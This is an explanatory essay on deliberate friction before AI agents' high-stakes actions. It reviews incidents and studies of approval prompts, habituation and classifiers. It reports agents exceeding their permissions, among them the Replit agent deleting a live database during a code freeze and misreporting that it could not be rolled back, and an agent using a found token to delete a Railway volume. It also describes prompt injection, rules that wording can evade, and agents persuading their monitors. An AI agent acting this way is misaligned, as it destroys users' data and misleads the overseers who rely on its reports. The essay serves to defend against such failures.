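# Deliberate friction before high-stakes actions by AI agents

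## What friction means when an AI agent asks for approval

Deliberate friction is time or effort that designers add before an action can go ahead. For example, a bank might delay a large transfer, or a website might make a customer type a phrase before closing an account. Designers usually add friction to high-stakes actions, which could cause large harm that is hard to reverse. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending payments. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask a person for approval, usually with a plain prompt that the person can answer with one click or keystroke. It is an open question whether making approval slower or harder would stop more harmful actions or just irritate the person who gives it.

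In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent came from Replit, whose service builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. After the deletion, the agent reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

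The code freeze was only an instruction in a chat. Testing and live use shared one database, so the agent had direct access to the live data, and no software screened its commands before they reached the database. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code, though in a video Lemkin gave the same number for warnings against making up records. Either way, another warning would not have helped. Lemkin complained that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" (AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

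Replit now gives each published app a separate live database, which the agent can read through a read-only copy but cannot modify. Changes to the database's structure move from the test version to the live one only when the user publishes and approves them. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. Friction should also be enforced by the software, because a waiting period that the agent has merely been told to observe is still an instruction, however strongly worded.

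### From tool call to approval

A language model cannot delete or pay anything by itself. It writes out a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs (cancel an order, number 123), and ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, either carries the call out or doesn't. That handover is where a gate can go. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the sequence for its own toolkit:

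1. The software records the call as an interruption and does not run it.
2. It returns the pending call together with a saved state of the whole run.
3. A person, or a policy that someone wrote in advance, approves or rejects the call.
4. The run resumes from the saved state.

A developer can store the saved state and resume the run much later, so it is technically easy to wait overnight for a colleague's answer.

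An agent should not ask a person to approve every tool call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person, based on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban. But these rules match the text of a command, so they catch only the forms their author thought of. For example, a rule that blocks `git push` (which sends code to a shared server) does not catch the same command written as `git -C . push`.

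The person then sees fairly little information. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a line saying that the command requires approval. The person can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for similar commands, switch to an automatic mode, or say no. The command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

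The model writes the description in an approval request, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) puts the harness's own warning above it. It also recommends giving each request its own identifier, because a harness that stores only "the current request" can apply a person's click to a request they never saw.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in a mode where a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the agent's calls in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier's input leaves out the agent's prose and descriptions so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". Human approvers still see the description. If the worry about persuasion is sound for a classifier, it probably applies to a tired person too.

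Even with the classifier, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that live users depend on. If software takes over routine approvals, people are left with the high-stakes ones, where a delay or a second signature is easiest to justify.

### One invoice and five kinds of friction

Suppose an agent handles a firm's invoices. An email arrives in the name of a long-standing supplier, with an invoice for £48,000 and notice of a new bank account. The agent asks the finance manager to approve both changing the supplier's bank details and paying the invoice.

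The request may be legitimate, or a fraudster may have forged the email. The agent may have picked the wrong supplier from a list of similar names. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent told to "cancel my job" chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Or hidden text in the attachment may have redirected the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The approval prompt could look the same to the manager in all these cases, and a plain prompt lets the manager send the money with one click.

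A hold is a forced delay between the approval of an action and its execution. The manager approves a payment on Monday at ten, and it leaves on Tuesday at ten unless someone cancels it. Holds already protect databases from agents. In April 2026 an agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete a live storage volume at Railway, a hosting company. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays the customer's complaint that one call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, reports that every deletion now waits 48 hours, however the command is sent.

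Typed confirmation requires a person to type a specified text before an action goes ahead. Code-hosting sites use it before deleting a project, usually asking for the project's name. Here the manager might have to type the supplier's name, the amount and the last four digits of the new account. This protects better against accidental approvals than against mistaken beliefs, because if the digits appear in the request itself, a deceived manager will accurately copy the fraudster's number.

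Step-up authentication requires fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action, even when the user is already logged in. The manager who logged in at nine must still touch a security key or enter a code from a phone before the bank details change. An agent that is using the manager's open session cannot change them if it has no access to the key or the phone. The agent in the Railway case faced no such check and needed only the token it found on disk.

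A two-person rule requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it happens. The finance director would get a separate request, and the payment would go through only if both people approved it. Some software teams report a similar practice. Half of the 203 developers who answered the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported that they require additional human review for high-risk changes.

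In read-back, the approver states the action, aloud or in writing, before it goes ahead, as a pilot repeats a clearance to a controller. The manager might write, "Move this supplier to the account ending 4471 and send £48,000 there today." A colleague or a program then compares the sentence with the pending action. Read-back takes more effort than copying a string because the manager has to understand the request to restate it. The manager could defeat it by pasting in the agent's own description.

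### Four things friction might do

All five take up the manager's time, but their effects differ, so people can't usefully argue about whether "friction works" until it is clear which effect they mean.

Some friction is meant to direct attention to the action. Typed confirmation and read-back mostly have this aim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase "strategic friction" for steps that make a person do mental work before or during an agent's run. One step it suggests is asking, at a high-stakes moment, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That question works well for the invoice, because the approval rests entirely on one email. Typing "48000" draws attention to the amount, which may well be correct, and away from the account number, where the risk is. It matters which details a step makes people attend to, and a designer has to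 guess that in advance.

Friction can also be a check on who is approving. A security key shows that the manager, or someone holding the manager's key, is present, but not whether the £48,000 is going to the right place. A manager fooled by a forged email will still pass the check.

Friction can also mean bringing in another person, which helps only if that person has something the first lacks. The director may know that the supplier never changes banks, or may be better rested than the manager. But if both read the same summary from the same agent, they may both believe a false statement in it.

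A delay also gives new information time to arrive. During a one-day hold, someone can ring the supplier on the number already on file, or the bank can raise a query about the account, so the hold can help even if the manager never reconsiders. No person approved the Railway deletion, so nothing that works on an approver could have helped. A 48-hour hold could have, because a business tends to notice quickly that its database has gone. It may not notice a misdirected payment until the real supplier chases the invoice weeks later, so the same hold is much less useful for payments unless somebody has the job of checking them during that time.

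Real systems combine these effects. Waiting for the director also delays the payment, and reaching for a security key also interrupts a hurried click. If losses fall after a bank or a software company adds friction, we can't tell from the drop alone which effect caused it.

### Why an agent's request is a different case

Most confirmation boxes were developed for a person's own commands. When someone deletes a folder and the computer asks whether they are sure, they can check the question against what they meant to do. Someone approving an agent's action did not form the plan. Abdelwahab writes that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of a task, which can drift. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, points out that the agent may choose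 its commands as the task unfolds. The approver then has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the job they handed over. The finance manager never decided to change the supplier's account, so they have little besides the request itself to judge it by.

Managers have long approved payments that clerks prepared, but an agent can send requests much faster than a clerk. Anthropic writes that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from permission prompts and approve nearly all of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds of prompts in a single session. An invoice agent that asks about every payment would bury the £48,000 request among thirty that should be approved. Classifiers and allow rules can reduce the number of requests, so that number is partly a design choice. Any friction added to the £48,000 request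 has to work on someone who may already have answered the other thirty.

There are three main views of what friction would do for the person approving an action. The first is that interrupting people as they decide makes them think instead of approving by reflex. The second is that it annoys people until they stop reading the prompts and then switch them off. The third is that a safeguard deserves trust only if it works without the approver's attention, as Replit's block on agent changes to the live database does.

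## The view that friction makes people think

On this view, people make most decisions quickly because quick judgment usually works. They save careful thought for the few cases that seem to need it, and an approval prompt seldom seems to. A finance manager who has approved thirty sound requests this morning will probably approve a £48,000 one just as quickly, even if a minute's thought would have raised a doubt. A well-placed interruption gives the manager time to think and a reason to do so.

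This view draws on dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 relies on rules of thumb, which even experts use. These rules are often right but fail in predictable ways. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies the theory to AI advice. It suggests that people rarely weigh each piece of advice and instead act on a general opinion of how good the AI is. Adding an explanation doesn't help much, because checking it takes the effort people are avoiding, and the explanation can even make the AI look more competent.

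The proposed remedy, the cognitive forcing function, comes from medicine. Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. A forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that is meant to interrupt a quick judgment and prompt analysis, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative. Another response is to teach doctors about common biases in advance, but Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more. That is plausible, since the teaching helps only if doctors remember it when they make a diagnosis.

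### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on AI advice with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another, so participants could catch the error by looking carefully at the photograph.

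Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the advice at once with an explanation, in some cases along with the AI's confidence. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They waited 30 seconds for the advice, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- They decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

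Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of each 12. The results cover 199 people. The researchers excluded another 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
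| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with an ordinary explanation did far worse than people who had no advice. Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of that loss, but people still followed the AI's wrong choice 48% of the time.

The bottom row shows that forcing made almost no difference to overall performance. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the total by about five points, but it rose by one. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, against 72% with ordinary explanations. That gap is too small to be sure of, but we would expect it if forcing made people more doubtful in general, including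 about some good advice.

In the meal task, rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting bad advice, but the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious when approving payments. If the finance manager doubts a genuine invoice, the firm loses a few minutes to a phone call, whereas trusting a forged one could cost £48,000. Friction could therefore be worth having even if it left the manager's overall accuracy unchanged, provided that it raised the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the check stops.

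Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The correlations show a clearer link between dislike and benefit. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Perhaps people disliked the thinking itself. But catching an AI in several mistakes is also a good reason to trust it less, so some of the dislike may result from the benefit. Either way, a firm that lets its staff choose their favourite approval prompt may end up catching fewer mistakes.

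The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but getting the whole answer right, including the replacement, was much harder. Among people who enjoy effort, forcing raised the rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%, while the others showed no significant gain. Yet the people who enjoy effort liked the forcing designs less than the others did. The researchers suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

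### Handling the text that matters

The meal designs interrupted people without directing them to any particular detail. Many security prompts have one line that matters most, such as the name of the company whose software is about to run. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013) compared ways of getting people to read that line. Some designs only drew the eye to it. Others delayed the risky option, in some cases until the person had moved the pointer across the line or typed it out.

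In two of their experiments, participants saw what looked like an installation request from their operating system, with clues that the software might be harmful. People shown the designs that held back the risky option were significantly less likely to ignore the clues. In a third experiment, the researchers made people dismiss a harmless dialog many times, then put critical information in a field that had been useless until then. The same kinds of design made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

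Everyone in that third experiment had gone through the repetition, so it couldn't show how much the repetition had reduced attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) added groups with little repetition in *Harder to Ignore?*. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the changed text was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after little. The share also fell with some of the other designs, but the researchers found no such drop with the two that made people interact with the text itself.

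This is some of the best evidence for the view because it addresses habituation, the decline in response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. However, it covers one short session, not months of daily use. For the invoice, the evidence supports having the manager type the new account number rather than the amount.

### Waiting compared with working

If friction works by giving people time, a plain wait should be enough. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait did about as well as the other two forcing designs, with no significant differences. But participants could study a photograph and work out their own answer while they waited.

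In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an assistant that began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the wait made no difference to how people used the assistant, but they rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful after 2 seconds than after the longer waits. The same model wrote the answers in every group, but participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A pause before an agent makes its request could therefore increase the approver's trust for no good reason. It is probably safer to put the pause after the request appears and to tell the approver that it is there for checking.

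*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between waiting and working. Its 398 participants each wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group used a system called Engage-to-Unlock, which offered a chatbot that gave guidance. A second chatbot, which would write text, unlocked only after the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. In the fourth group, the writing chatbot unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the third group, regardless of what the participant had written. Everyone then judged eight passages about the same material without using AI. Four of the passages contained an error.

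People who had used Engage-to-Unlock judged the passages in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 minutes for the equal-wait group and 22.2 for the ordinary chatbot group. They had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than the ordinary chatbot group, so the two groups took the same total time. Thinking first seems to have made the later checking quicker, but it did not make it significantly more accurate. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and people both spotted and correctly classified 44% of errors with Engage-to-Unlock and 45% with the equal wait.

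The comparison with the equal wait is also weaker than it looks. Su and colleagues recruited that group later and separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it, and a timer fault kept the writing chatbot locked for 14 of the group's 94 members. Even if the speed advantage is real, it is of limited use to someone approving a payment, because a faster decision helps the firm little if the manager still misses a forged invoice.

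Friction can also make people work harder at the interface without making them think harder about the task. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people tried six kinds of friction while writing short answers. All six increased workload, time and the feeling of owning the text, but their effects on memory varied more. With an ordinary chatbot, people could later recall 38% of what they had written. A chatbot that replied only with questions raised that by 40 points, but making people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied did not reliably improve recall. When the system kept hiding the chatbot's reply, one participant spent effort coping with "this sudden loss of info" instead of working on the argument. Participants had no harmful actions to catch, so the study couldn't measure whether friction helps people catch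 them.

Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar lesson, which used coloured highlights to mark doubtful claims and omissions in AI-written text. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction, and too much burdened them needlessly.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now list their planned steps so that a person can check the approach. In the experiment closest to approving an agent's work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing questions make people check such plans more carefully. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

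Participants first rated whether the AI's work was ready to use. One group then had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions works best. People who answered it accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question did so most often. But only the difference between those two groups was significant, and neither question did significantly better than the plain button.

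Another of the paper's analyses seems to point the other way. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions question, 52% for the plain button and 58% for the what-if question. This analysis may have counted correct answers as incorrect ones, because it also makes the tasks with errors look easier, while the raw results show that people found them harder. Ghosh and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, and until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

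Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how such a question might help. Some participants who had skipped the plan went back to read it, and some returned to the source material. One had skimmed the draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions question prompted that person to return to a particular step, where they saw that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have.

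The participants could choose from assumptions that a language model had written or enter their own. A firm that copied this design would need to make sure the list included the assumption most likely to be false, and it should not let the agent making the request write the list.

### Keeping approvers able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues look beyond single decisions to what happens over months. They argue that people who hand more and more work to agents lose the knowledge of the task, the attention and the habit of doubt that good oversight requires. A manager who no longer checks invoices by hand, for example, gradually gets worse at recognising a strange one.

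Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident, simple summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. They infer this risk from how training works and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

Some of their proposals would fit the invoice case well. One is pre-commitment, in which a person records their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The manager could enter the account number the firm has on file before the prompt shows the new one, which would make the mismatch hard to miss. The prompt could also offer several options instead of a yes or no, such as paying the old account, paying the new one or ringing the supplier first.

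Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through carrying out a plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and that heavy reliance on AI weakens their ability to use them.

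Mitchell and colleagues argue for their proposals but do not test them. Besides friction, they recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the approver catches them. They note that such measures keep working even when the approver's judgment is failing.

### Low stakes and paid participants

One fair objection is that participants in these experiments had little to lose. Buçinca and colleagues paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch, and the worst outcome was an imaginary meal with too many carbohydrates. They accept that testing a single non-critical task is a key limitation, but reply that experts also rely on rules of thumb when making critical decisions. The idea of forcing functions came from clinicians, whose mistakes can kill people, so high stakes do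 not seem to guarantee careful thought.

I would expect the stakes themselves to matter in both directions.

A finance manager responsible for £48,000 has more reason to look closely than someone earning $2.50, so friction may add less. But the manager also has other work to finish and a supplier waiting for payment, and so has less patience for an interruption.

Two other differences between the experiments and the workplace seem more serious. One is how often the AI is wrong. In the experiments, it erred on a quarter of the meals and three of the five plans, so participants who stayed alert soon had errors to catch. An approver at work may see hundreds of sound requests before a harmful one, and by then may be answering even a well-designed question out of habit.

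The other is whether the approver has the necessary evidence. The high-carbohydrate ingredient was visible in the photograph, and people working without AI still found it only about half the time on the questions that the AI got wrong. A forged invoice may contain nothing that looks wrong. If so, thinking harder can help only by leading the manager to call the supplier on the number already on file.

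## The view that people stop reading and switch the prompts off

A finance manager who answers thirty requests a day gets into the habit of clicking yes, because the click ends the interruption and nearly always does no harm. Refusing is less rewarding. Salerno and colleagues note that coding agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, which can mean another prompt. If the manager approves a forged invoice, the firm may not find out for weeks, and by then the manager will have approved hundreds more requests without learning from the mistake.

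On this view, prompts train people to approve, and extra friction makes each request more annoying without correcting that habit. People then look for the setting that turns requests off, and someone who finds it is worse protected than someone who half-reads. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions through automatically. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is in general. But a firm that adds a ten-second delay to all thirty of the manager's requests should worry that the manager will switch to automatic approval.

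### How a warning fades

Habituation can set in without the person noticing. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory called dual-process theory, which is unrelated to System 1 and System 2. When someone first sees a warning, the brain builds a model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares the warning with this model. If they match, the response weakens and the person relies on the model instead of looking properly, but if they differ, attention returns. The model also fades when the person stops seeing the warning, so some of the lost attention should come back overnight.

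People are likely to stop reading approval prompts because a request to pay £48,000 into a new account usually has the same layout as a request to pay £48 for stationery.

Vance and colleagues tested the theory on 15 people, who lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day for five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, for example by turning red or jiggling. New software pictures each day helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

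Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points, down from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. The varied warnings held attention better.

The researchers also built an app store to test whether people obey warnings, which a brain scan can't show. Every weekday for three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three Android apps from the store. The researchers forbade apps that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students first had to pass a quiz on the four permissions, and they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps.

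Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 saw a permission warning that always looked the same and 47 saw one that kept changing. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, the group with the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and the other group rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and over a third of those listed a forbidden permission. People who supervise coding agents can see far more prompts with far fewer bad ones among them, so their attention may well fade faster.

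Habituation probably accounts for at least part of the decline. The students may also have worked out that the threat was empty, because installing a forbidden app did them no visible harm. But that was true for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the changing warning worked so much better.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous when the experiment ended. They rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. This suggests that a firm may not be able to fix careless approvals with a training course.

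Developers show a similar gap between knowing and checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve agent actions without close review. Perhaps this is because heavy users run into more incidents and more prompts. But 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so these people are not careless in general.

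### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Some inattention may be good sense. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are often making a rational choice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, day after day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims get anything back. By Herley's test, advice does more good than harm only if

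cost of following it < Δp × H,

where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

This can allow very little time. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing it up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Following advice for longer than that each day takes more time than it saves, even if the advice stops the attack completely. Herley put the share of users who fell for phishing at 0.37% a year. At ten hours per victim, spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take users 164 times as much time as dealing with phishing.

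Herley's most striking example is the certificate error, which a browser shows when it can't confirm a website's identity. As far as he could determine, practically all the certificate errors users saw were false alarms, mostly from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so they didn't set off the warning, and people who had learned to click past it were right that it rarely meant an attack.

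The calculation gives a different result for the finance manager. Suppose one request in 7,500, or about one a year, is a forged invoice for £48,000. The average request then carries an expected loss of £6.40. A check that caught half the forgeries would save £3.20 per request, enough to pay for nearly five minutes of the manager's time at £40 an hour. If the firm checked only large payments, it could justify spending far longer on each. Herley's argument is therefore much stronger against friction on trivial requests than on high-stakes ones.

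However, the firm gets the £3.20 and the manager does the work. Herley found a similar split in online banking, where banks generally refunded unauthorised transfers, so customers had little of their own money at risk. A manager with a full inbox may be sensible to hurry, even if the firm would prefer otherwise.

Herley thinks that much security advice has some benefit, and he doesn't tell people to ignore it. He wants experts to measure how often attacks succeed, drop outdated advice, and aim the rest at the people most at risk. He admits that nobody knows the victimisation rate for many attacks. Similarly, a firm that doesn't know how often its agent makes a harmful request can't say how many seconds to spend checking each request.

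The effort of following separate rules also adds up. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008), asking why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves, and also what they thought the company would gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a certain point and then comply less, so companies should use this limited willingness where it matters most. The interviews can show how people explain their behaviour, but they can't measure how much effort anyone is willing to make or how much of that willingness a prompt uses up.

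If the idea is right, typed confirmation for the £48,000 payment could fail because of the 29 trivial approvals before it. Asking about fewer small payments would then be an easy way to get the manager to take more care over large ones. It should also reduce habituation, since the manager would see the prompt less often. Changing the prompt's appearance might help with habituation too, but it wouldn't save the manager any time.

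### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything it shows them. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including a request that they should refuse.

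Anthropic ran a controlled study, which it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

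Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused 6 of those it allowed.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce that pattern, though there may be other causes. For example, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

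But even near the start, about 83% of the dangerous commands got through. Repetition within the session can't explain most of those failures. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, and others may have read the command without seeing the danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information to judge it by.

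People in the test may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because their own work wasn't at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was deciding whether to make its classifier the default.

The catch rate doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The same test included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The later study suggests that few people check that carefully, at least when the prompts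 are plain and the project isn't theirs.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm. This comparison was less controlled, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

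These results were part of Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. People still get some prompts, because Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

All the testers saw plain prompts, so the study can't show whether typed confirmations, holds or second approvers would have stopped the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved. It is strong evidence against relying on a one-click prompt, but it doesn't show whether a harder prompt would do better or just lead people to switch prompts off sooner. The experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people had to interact with the important text, give some reason to hope that a harder prompt would do better.

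### What better design can achieve

The largest body of evidence on whether people heed warnings in real life comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Both browsers have changed a great deal since, so the figures are out of date, but they showed that people heed at least some warnings.

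| Share of warnings that users clicked through, 2013 | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The gap between the browsers on certificate errors suggests that design matters, though design wasn't the only difference. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users never saw a warning there that they could turn back from. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

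The other pattern in the table fits Herley's argument rather well. In both browsers, people clicked through certificate errors far more often than malware and phishing warnings. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas certificate errors often came from harmless sites. There were also signs of fatigue, as Chrome users clicked through the most common type of certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and did so faster.

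Extra clicks did little to stop people. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware warning and Firefox required only one, yet Chrome users bypassed it more often. Of the Firefox users who reached the last dialog before an unverified site, 85% confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that any further click just carries out that decision. If so, asking the finance manager "Are you sure?" a second time would add friction and catch very little.

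Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with plainer language, a more prominent "Back to safety" button, and the link to proceed hidden behind an "Advanced" button. SecurityWeek reports that the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled experiment and from 37% to 62% in wider use. People's understanding barely improved, so the design worked by steering them towards the safe choice even when they didn't know why it was safe.

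Steering people is harder when they are reviewing an agent's requests. People usually lose little by turning back from a suspicious website, but if most of an agent's requests are sound, a prompt that nudged people to refuse would block a lot of good work. An approval prompt has to help people tell the bad request from the good ones, which Chrome's redesigned warning didn't need to do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts designed for that purpose. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

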